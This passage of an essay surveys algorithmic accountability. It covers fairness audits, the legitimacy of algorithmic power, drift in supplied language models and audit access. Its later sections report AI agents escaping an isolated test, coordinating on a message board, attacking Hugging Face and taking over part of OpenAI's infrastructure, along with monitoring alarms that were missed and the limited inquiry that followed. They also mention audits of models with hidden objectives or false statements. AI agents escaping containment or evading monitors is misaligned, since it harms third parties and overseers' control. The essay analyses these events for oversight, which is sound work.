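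The weights also can't show who chose the rule or why. The developers of the health software that Obermeyer's team studied may have believed that costs were a good guide to illness, but their rule would have had the same weights if they had meant to favour frequent visitors. The weights are better evidence of whose interests a rule serves than of people's effective social power, though Kasy and Abebe offer them as one measure of it. Kasy has since concentrated on who sets the goal, arguing in *The Means of Prediction and the Production Function of AI* (2026) that control of data, computing power, expertise and energy determines who decides what AI systems optimise for.

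Other researchers object to the effects of enforcing fairness tests. In *Designing equitable algorithms*, Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues (2023) argue that forcing an algorithm to meet popular fairness criteria often harms the marginalised groups the criteria are meant to help, and can leave every group worse off. In Broward, for example, women posed a lower risk than men with the same COMPAS score, so a ban on using sex as an input might lead judges to detain more women than necessary.

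### When power over people is legitimate

A common reply to the second wave is that power is too vague to measure. Diakopoulos's four decisions, for example, help reporters see where software exercises power but not how much. In *Automatic Authorities* (2024), the philosopher Seth Lazar says one party has power over another if it can affect how well the other's life goes, what options they have, or what they believe and want. He suggests comparing cases by the power's degree (how strongly the party can affect the other), scope (how much of the other's life it covers), and concentration (how many people are subject to the same party).

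Northpointe had a high degree of power because its scores could help keep someone in jail. The scope of that power was narrow, but the power was concentrated, since one company's choice between definitions of fairness affected thousands of cases in many places. A social media feed may have only a tiny influence on each voter, but that could be enough to change an election in an evenly divided country. These comparisons don't produce a single number, but they are precise enough for a regulator to decide which systems to examine first.

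Lazar then sets three tests for whether power is justified: what it is for, how its holder uses it, and who holds it. Using power for good ends passes only the first test. People are still at risk if the holder can change its mind without having to explain itself, and they are not governing themselves if they never gave the holder the right to decide.

Lazar's example comes from the COVID-19 pandemic, when health authorities wanted phone apps that would help their staff trace infected people's contacts. To work properly on most phones, these apps had to use technology from Apple and Google. To protect privacy, the companies designed it so that it could not pass information to human contact tracers. Lazar argues that this decision belonged to the health authorities of democratic countries, and leaves open whether the companies struck the right balance between privacy and public health.

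Some people would trust Apple more than their own government with a list of everyone they had met. Democratic authority does not remove that distrust of government, since a majority can vote to spy on a minority. A city council might therefore have the right to decide whether its police use facial recognition, but still fail the other tests if it approves the technology for tracking protesters or gives people no way to contest a match. It is also unclear who should authorise a company with users in 150 countries, because Lazar holds that authority must come from the community subject to the power, and those users have no common parliament.

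Lazar would make algorithmic power answerable rather than abolish it. In *Lecture I* (2024), a version of which appeared the next year as *Governing the Algorithmic City*, he argues that people gain too much from search engines and social networks to give them up. Somebody also needs power to stop users from harassing one another. Facebook's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about users' posts, shows how hard it is to make such power answerable. Lazar considers the board's procedures impeccable and many of its rulings reasonable, but he thinks it lacks the authority to govern because Facebook created it unilaterally.

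Software can also impose rules that users cannot break, which older theories of authority mostly don't cover. Those theories are about when people must obey a law, which assumes that they could break it. Meta, for example, put a four-foot boundary around each user's avatar in its virtual world so that nobody could grope another user's avatar. Lazar argues that Meta still needs a right to impose this rule, even though users cannot disobey it.

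### Giving affected people a way to make demands

*Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (2024) also treats legitimacy as a relation between decision-makers and the people they decide about. *A relationship and not a thing* develops a practical version of this idea. Under Bovens's definition of accountability, a company answers to a forum such as a regulator. The paper adds that the regulator must answer to the public, because a regulator that depends on companies for its information will gradually adopt their priorities. An assessment is therefore useful only to the extent that it lets affected people demand changes.

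American courts offer few such opportunities. To sue in a federal court, a person must show a concrete injury that has happened or is about to happen, that the defendant caused it, and that the court can remedy it. Williams could sue because the police had arrested him. Someone who only fears a false match would find it much harder to sue, and there is no legal way to demand that a vendor discard biased training data. In another case, Black video makers accused YouTube of restricting their videos because of race. The court dismissed the claim because the video makers had no evidence of intentional discrimination, and YouTube did not have to document how its filters worked.

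The paper's model is the environmental impact assessment, which US law has required for many large projects since 1969. A developer studies the likely damage and submits the results to a government agency. If the agency accepts a poor assessment, people affected by its decision can sue the agency, which is easier than suing the developer. They can argue that the assessment left out an important effect, measured one badly, or should have led the agency to choose a less harmful design. The public also changed what counted as an impact. Lawsuits and public pressure over polluting sites in poor neighbourhoods helped bring about an order that agencies consider environmental justice.

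Under a similar law for algorithms, residents could sue a city for accepting an assessment of facial recognition that covered only error rates. A court might order the city to study whether people were staying away from protests. But environmental cases often depend on whether the agency followed the right procedure, so the city could do the study and still approve the system. Suing also takes money and expert witnesses, and a wealthy group could use the same right to delay a system that would help poorer people.

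Affected people can also help work out what an evaluation should cover. For *Data Patching*, Rahman, Ahmed and Sultana (2026) interviewed 41 people in Bangladesh who had had trouble using one institution's records, such as medical reports or school certificates, at another. Often both institutions had followed their own rules, so each would have passed its own audit. The problem was in the connection between them, and individuals had to fix it themselves by paying gatekeepers, collecting the same evidence again or piecing together scattered records. Some still failed because no institution was responsible for the connection.

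Rahman and colleagues propose an audit that starts with the citizen and covers the connections between institutions. Wieringa's "integral" account of a whole system has a similar aim, but the interviews show where an auditor should look. The interviews cannot show how common the problem is, because the researchers recruited only people who had experienced it. Being interviewed also doesn't give people power over an institution. For that, they would need some say in the audit's standards, or a regulator that had to respond to the audit's findings.

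### Judging systems by their effects

Ben Green, who teaches information and public policy at the University of Michigan, developed similar doubts by building algorithms for cities. He described one project to Justin Hendrix of Tech Policy Press in *A Data Science Playbook for Social Justice* (2026). His team built a model for Memphis that predicted which run-down properties needed investment. The web platform stopped working soon after the team handed it over because the city had no staff to maintain it. The city also lacked the money to repair or demolish the buildings the model identified.

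Green's book *Algorithmic Realism*, published in October 2026, criticises what he calls algorithmic formalism, the habit of judging an algorithm by mathematical properties such as accuracy. In *Ben Green on Algorithmic Realism* (2026), a short summary of the book, he proposes judging an algorithm above all by what happens when people use it. He sets out a procedure for data scientists that runs from choosing a problem to retiring the tool. Guillaud (2026), in *Pour un réalisme algorithmique*, an essay on the book, notes that the book moves from fairness measures to changing the structures behind inequality.

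The same prediction can have opposite effects depending on who uses it, and a test of its accuracy could not reveal the difference. Green also worked on an algorithm meant to help prevent gun violence, while police departments around the country were using similar systems to arrest people at risk instead of supporting them.

Kentucky's courts provide stronger evidence. According to research that Narayanan cites, white defendants benefited more than Black defendants when the state introduced risk scores for bail. This happened because judges in mostly white rural counties responded by releasing more people, while judges in racially mixed cities changed their decisions less. The scores were not more biased than the judges, and an auditor who examined only the scores would have missed the difference in how judges responded to them.

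Measuring effects takes longer and costs more than measuring error rates, and people may be harmed before anyone has measured the effects. A city can reduce this risk by first trying a system in a few districts and comparing them with the rest. But even a good trial can't determine which effects matter most. If a system reduces burglaries but increases police stops, somebody has to decide whether the trade-off is worthwhile, which raises Lazar's question again of who has the right to decide.

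### What refusal costs, and what bias findings achieve

Refusing a system means giving up any good it might have done. In 2018, Jon Kleinberg and colleagues simulated the use of an algorithm in bail decisions. They estimated that it could reduce crime by up to 24.7 per cent without jailing more people, or reduce jailing by up to 41.9 per cent without increasing crime. Either change could also narrow racial disparities. If courts could achieve this, a ban would keep many people in jail unnecessarily. But the estimates depend on judges following the algorithm, and many judges in Kentucky did not follow theirs.

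Megan Stevenson and Sandra Mayson questioned detention itself by asking people to choose between being the victim of certain crimes and spending various lengths of time in jail. They concluded from the answers that even a short detention does so much harm that only an extremely high risk of serious crime could justify it, and that no existing tool can identify people that dangerous. Hypothetical choices are rough evidence. The result is compatible with Kleinberg's, because an algorithm could make better bail decisions than judges and still recommend detaining people who should not be detained.

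An important advantage of bias findings over broader criticism is that they sometimes lead to changes. Narayanan, despite his objections, credits public scrutiny and legal pressure with several: Amazon scrapped a résumé-screening tool that was biased against women, Facebook changed how it delivers certain advertisements, and British police altered a risk tool that flagged too many people from poor neighbourhoods. A disparity is fairly easy to measure, most people see at once why it is wrong, and the law often already forbids it.

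Narayanan thinks such successes are rare, and that a right of appeal is much harder to win, because appeals require staff and automation was supposed to save money. In the Netherlands, officials used an automated system to accuse people of welfare fraud, often based on flawed data and with no chance to appeal. The prime minister and his cabinet eventually resigned over the scandal.

Narayanan would leave the hardest questions to democratic politics. In 2016 reporters found that white residents were more than twice as likely as Black residents to live where Amazon offered free same-day delivery. Amazon said it had chosen these areas based on cost and efficiency. A fairness formula can't be used to determine how far a retailer should go to make up for centuries of segregation, so Narayanan wants the public to debate it. But he notes that redistribution is unpopular with American voters, so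 campaigners might win less by putting the question to them than by taking a bias finding to court under existing discrimination law.

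## From 2023: auditing language models supplied by others

A finding of bias helps in court only if it applies to the software that made the decisions. That became harder to ensure from 2023, as organisations began to use general-purpose language models that run on a supplier's computers. A bank might send each loan application to such a model with its own instructions and act on the reply. The bank is accountable to the applicant and the ombudsman, but the supplier decides when to change or withdraw the model and might not tell the bank.

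*Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) cites an early example in which Chen, Zaharia and Zou put the same questions to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in March and June 2023. By June, the models' handling of mathematics, sensitive questions and code had changed a great deal, and the supplier had not disclosed when or how it had updated them.

Suppliers can also cut customers off. Davis, Martin and Moon (2026), in *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, describe how Belo, an Argentine financial start-up, lost access to Anthropic's Claude without warning. This disrupted more than 60 accounts, and Belo could appeal only through an online form. This is the old problem of many hands, except that one party can now withdraw the product while others are using it. Legal responsibility is also unclear, because the EU's AI Act leaves it uncertain how much a company must modify a supplied model before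 it takes on legal duties of its own.

### The same pitch, thirteen months apart

Facchini wanted to know how long a fairness audit of a supplied model stays valid. In a test that imitated a venture capital fund, Facchini gave each model a start-up pitch and a short profile of the founder, then asked it whether to invest and how many euros. The profiles differed only in the founder's name, the matching pronouns and the university. The 36 names signalled the founder's gender and one of six origins. Three of the universities were elite (Harvard, Oxford and Tsinghua) and three were less prestigious universities in the same countries (Utah, Sussex and the Harbin Institute of Technology). This made 216 profiles, and Facchini tested each model on every profile 25 times per pitch.

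| Round | Models | Pitches | Calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 September 2025 | 4 | 1 | 21,600 |
| 14 September 2026 | 6 | 1 | 32,400 |
| 18–19 October 2026 | 6 | 6 | 194,400 |
| Total | | | 248,400 |

The models came from OpenAI, Google, DeepSeek and Mistral, with Anthropic added in 2026.

The preference for elite universities persisted. It appeared in all 16 runs on the original pitch, which was for a language-learning tool. Across the six pitches of the last round, it remained statistically significant in 33 of the 36 combinations of model and pitch after a correction for multiple tests. The three exceptions all involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

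By September 2026, Google and Mistral had retired the versions that Facchini tested in 2025, and the hosting service Together AI had withdrawn DeepSeek's from the route Facchini used. Only OpenAI's GPT-4.1 was still available under the same name. The extra money it gave elite founders had fallen from about €17,000 to €13,000, and its earlier preference for founders with French names had disappeared. Taken together, the nine effects Facchini measured had changed by more than chance would easily explain (p = 0.005). No single change was significant under the strictest test, which allowed for differences between names, so the evidence for an overall change is stronger than the evidence for any individual one. A repeat five weeks later gave much the same results as September's, so ordinary variation between runs is a less likely explanation.

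The replacement models favoured elite founders too, but by different amounts.

| Supplier | Extra for elite founders, old model | Extra for elite founders, replacement |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | €12,966 | €24,987 |
| Google | €32,141 | €21,051 |
| DeepSeek | €31,421 | €75,055 |
| Mistral | €24,084 | €19,691 |

These averages count a rejection as zero. Facchini tested both OpenAI models on the same day in 2026, and the other pairs a year apart. Of the changes in this table, only DeepSeek's remained statistically significant after correcting for all the comparisons between old and new models.

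DeepSeek's preference for elite founders also shifted from how much they received to how often they were funded. The old model funded them 7 percentage points more often than others and gave those it funded €30,435 more. The replacement funded them 33 points more often but gave those it funded only €9,403 more. An auditor who compared only the amounts given to funded founders would have reported that the bias had shrunk by about two-thirds.

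The impact ratio, the measure that New York's Local Law 144 uses for hiring software, gives the opposite result. Half the profiles listed an elite university, so the published rates imply that the old model funded about 62 per cent of founders from elite universities and 56 per cent of the rest, a ratio of 0.89. For the replacement, the figures are about 91 and 57 per cent, a ratio of 0.63. The law does not cover investment decisions or the university a person attended, but a hiring tool whose ratio changed this much would fall from above the customary threshold of 0.80 to well below it, possibly while the employer was still displaying last year's audit.

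Whether a gap grew or shrank can depend on how it is measured. Between Mistral's old model and its replacement, the gap in euros fell from 24,084 to 19,691. Researchers often divide a gap by the standard deviation, and on that measure it rose from 0.23 (24,084 ÷ 106,000) to 0.50 (19,691 ÷ 39,000), because the new model's investments varied much less.

Facchini chose to track the preference for elite graduates partly because it was large enough to track, and does not claim that it is unfair. The study covers only one kind of decision, and Facchini worked out the theory after collecting the first two rounds, so those rounds are not an independent test of it. The preference also persisted, which limits the conclusion. An auditor who reported in 2025 that these suppliers' models favoured elite graduates would still have been right a year later, although the measurements of how strong the preference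 was and which part of the decision it affected would have been out of date.

### Notice periods and repeat audits

Suppliers do announce some changes in advance. Facchini compared their stated policies with the notice they gave for the models in the study.

| Company | Stated minimum notice | Notice given |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 months | 3 months for GPT-4.1 |
| Mistral | 6 months | 3 months for its 2025 model |
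| Anthropic | 60 days | no retirement yet |
| Together AI | 2 to 3 weeks | only a removal date for DeepSeek's 2025 model |
| Google | none for stable models | 3.5 months for its 2025 model |

OpenAI and Mistral each gave half the notice promised in their policies, though OpenAI's policy allows shorter notice for safety or compliance reasons. None of the contracts Facchini read guaranteed a stable model. The notice periods are mostly in online documentation, which the supplier can change at any time.

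Providers sometimes replace a model but keep accepting requests under its old name. On 8 October 2026, 24 days after Facchini's audit of Gemini 3.7 Flash, Google began sending requests for that model to Gemini 3.8 Flash. Google recorded the change in a changelog, but a customer who looked only at the model's replies would not have known about it.

Facchini proposes that a model should be audited again whenever it changes, regardless of the audit schedule, and that every reply should state which version produced it. Suppliers would have to announce changes. Regulators could also have auditors test successive models from the same supplier to find biases that carry over. Organisations that use the models should keep the exact instructions they give them, so that they can tell a change in the model from a change in their own test.

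The trigger works only if somebody knows about the change. Facchini found no announcement that would explain why GPT-4.1 behaved differently after a year. The cause may have been a new safety filter, different equipment or a substituted model. An organisation would therefore still need to run some tests on a fixed schedule, perhaps a small sample each month. It can avoid most of the problem by running an open-weight model, one whose files anyone can download, on its own computers. It then decides when the model changes, but it also has to maintain the system.

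### How much an auditor needs to see

Facchini did all of this with black-box access, as a paying customer. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, argued that auditors need more. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* called black-box access the necessary minimum and stressed that it lets auditors test the actual system, repeat the test easily, and use the same method on any model without understanding its design. The two positions are compatible, because the minimum access every audit needs may not be enough for a particular one.

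An exercise in which teams investigated a model with a hidden objective offers good evidence that deeper access helps auditors. A team that could inspect the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and its training data found the objective, while a team with only a customer's access did not.

Suppliers object that deeper access could expose trade secrets and personal information. The concern is reasonable, because researchers have extracted training text from commercial models using only ordinary queries. Auditors who could see a model's internals might learn far more, and the supplier could not undo the disclosure.

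Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, tried to measure how much access helps an auditor. They varied how much of the model the auditor could see, how many queries the auditor could make, and how much computing power the auditor had to analyse the responses. For each combination, they trained a small neural network, called a probe, to carry out the audit, and checked its results against known answers. They then drew contour lines connecting the combinations that performed equally well. If, for example, 100 queries with access to the model's internals worked as well as 400 without it, a supplier could offer the extra queries and keep the internals private.

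They applied this to three tasks. In the fairness task, the probe estimated the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups. A gap of 1 would mean approving everyone in one group and nobody in the other. The researchers built 1,650 small models with gaps of various sizes for this task. A larger probe reduced the average error by 0.02 to 0.10, and more queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10 if the probe was large enough to use them. Seeing inside the model reduced the error by only 0.01 to 0.03.

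Chance is the main limit on this task, as it was in the jobs-site example. Suppose an auditor submits 50 invented applicants from each of two groups, and the model approves 60 per cent of one group and 40 per cent of the other. The gap is 20 points, with a standard error of about 10. With 5,000 applicants from each group, the standard error falls to about 1 point. The auditor can collect these extra answers without access to the model's internals.

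Access mattered most in detecting altered audit evidence, where the company had passed off the model's response to something else as its response to the auditor's query. A probe that saw only final decisions did no better than guessing, however many queries it had. Access also helped most in detecting false statements by language models, though a limited view of the internals gave most of the benefit. The benefit varied between models. The probes did much worse on kinds of falsehood they had not been trained on, and seeing more of the model sometimes made this worse.

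The contrast between the tasks is more convincing than any exact figure for how many queries make up for less access. Two of the three tasks used models far smaller than a commercial language model, and the published maps show the best of 64 runs on the test data, which makes every combination look better than it would in practice. Still, the results are a good reason not to require the same level of access by law for every audit. A regulator checking hiring software could ask for a large allowance of free queries, while one that suspects a supplier of tampering with the evidence would need to see inside the model.

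### The inquiry into the Hugging Face breach

Accident investigators need access to the model, but they also need staff, records and the right to ask awkward questions. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability with some safeguards switched off. AI agents (models that carry out tasks by themselves) escaped the isolated test environment and broke into parts of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and data sets. On 20 July OpenAI connected the breach to its tests, and it disclosed this the next day.

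According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices. Two worked for METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, and one for Redwood Research. They found that about 1,200 agents had used an improvised message board and about 700 of them had joined the attack.

The researchers and OpenAI had agreed on seven questions, such as which models took part, what instructions they had and whether they concealed their actions. Six resembled questions that METR had already proposed for such inquiries. OpenAI asked for the seventh, on whether the test itself had contributed to the behaviour. The agreement excluded how well the safeguards had worked, how the behaviour arose in training, and how well OpenAI had investigated the breach.

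OpenAI's technical report states that an internal team had noticed message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, and the staff on call advised that the test did not need to stop. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported these missed warnings. A court or regulator would probably want to know why the tests continued, but the seven questions excluded this, so the public has only the company's account.

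The inquiry also covered only a limited period. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had asked the researchers to look only at 7 to 13 July. METR's report gives the agreed period as 26 June to 13 July, although nearly all the records it examined dated from 7 July or later. Both periods ended before the agents gained control of part of OpenAI's own infrastructure on 19 July. The campaign group Public Citizen, writing in Tech Policy Press, urged Congress to find out what happened between Hugging Face repelling the attack and OpenAI noticing it, a question the inquiry could not have answered.

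Within these limits, OpenAI cooperated a good deal. The first visit was planned for two days, but OpenAI invited the researchers back twice when they pointed out gaps in the data. They began with about 285 records of agents' actions and reasoning, and ended with about 1,300. They also interviewed nine OpenAI researchers at some length. The extra material let the visiting researchers correct mistakes, such as their belief that "PHASEONE" was a stage of a project when it was part of an agent's name.

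But the auditors depended on OpenAI for almost everything. They could not query the main model. OpenAI had blocked access to it and said its own researchers could not use it either. There was too much text to read, so the auditors relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it. That model had powered about 5 per cent of the agents in the attack, and METR acknowledges that it could not rule out that the model's analysis was misleading. METR took no payment, but used about $400,000 of free computing credit from OpenAI.

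OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report, apart from a general description of the inquiry's scope and terms. The private version quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning, and OpenAI allowed 30 in the public one. METR's report states that the company removed nothing else important to the conclusions, except where noted. The researchers also acknowledge that they worried about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators in, and that this affected some of their drafting and editing choices, but they stand by their findings. Their candour makes the report more credible, but a forum with a legal right of access would not have had this worry.

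Goyal and colleagues slightly overstate the case in calling this the sole external investigation. OpenAI also engaged the security company CrowdStrike to validate key findings, though CrowdStrike was acting as OpenAI's adviser. In Bovens's terms, METR and Redwood could question the actor and judge part of its conduct, but could not impose consequences. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) lists measures the company chose for itself, such as delaying training runs and monitoring agents' reasoning more closely.

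OpenAI did more than it legally had to. Under California's SB 53, developers of the most advanced models must report critical safety incidents, but Goyal and colleagues note that the law did not require OpenAI to report the breach. It defines such incidents narrowly, with a focus on deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks from a model's behaviour outside a test.

### Proposals for independent auditors

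Six months before the breach, *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposed a system that would remove several of these weaknesses. Independent auditors would check the safety and security claims of companies whose models are at most a year behind the best. They would examine each company as a whole, including models it uses only internally. This matters because OpenAI never intended to release the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack.

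The proposal has four levels of assurance. At Level 1, which the paper describes as the best of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. Brundage and colleagues recommend Level 1 as a baseline for all these companies. They recommend Level 2, which gives auditors more access to private information, as the next goal for the leading ones. At Level 4, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible, so for now a company might have misled its auditors even if the audit is favourable.

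Auditors would be able to widen their inquiries as problems emerged, whereas METR had to keep to its seven questions. The company could correct factual errors but not influence the conclusions. Auditors would state the assumptions behind each finding, and the finding would lapse automatically when those assumptions stopped being true, which is close to Facchini's answer to expiring audits. Brundage and colleagues also want a body to supervise the auditors, like the one that oversees US accounting firms. They want legal protection for researchers who test models in good faith, and want governments to require audits of the AI systems they buy.

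Auditors usually depend on the companies that pay them. The paper would require auditors to disclose their financial ties and wait before moving to or from a job in the industry, but it only calls for research into other ways of paying them. Several of its authors work for organisations that test AI systems, so they have experience of the obstacles but also stand to gain from demand for audits. Davis and colleagues suggest a further limit, citing a study in which 57 per cent of the measures for responsible AI examined a model and only 3 per cent a full system. An auditor could approve a supplier's model and still miss the harm caused by the instructions a bank gives it or the cut-off the bank chooses.

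Little of this was law by December 2026. The FRONTIER Act, which members of both parties support, reached the US House of Representatives on 23 July. According to an opinion article in Fortune (2026), it would create licensed "Independent Verification Organizations" so that companies no longer judge their own safety. In late November, Goyal and colleagues still described its audit requirements as a proposal. They also list recent laws in New York City, California and the EU as moves towards compulsory audits and similar assessments. The Californian law concerns children's safety with companion chatbots.

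The US government reviews some advanced models, but the public learns little from these reviews. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relayed a Wall Street Journal report that officials had told the government's testing centre to pause publishing its reviews. Semafor reported that the administration told companies in August that it would not publish its framework for voluntary reviews. Lori Trahan, a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, objected that oversight "belongs in a civilian agency, where it can be seen and questioned" (Nolan, 2026).

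Companies can still largely choose who examines them. In September 2026 Anthropic announced a partnership with the consultancy Accenture on "embedded evaluation", in which evaluators work inside the company. Goyal and colleagues expect such evaluators to have more access than outside auditors but less independence. The same month, Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reported that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to a British safety institute for testing.
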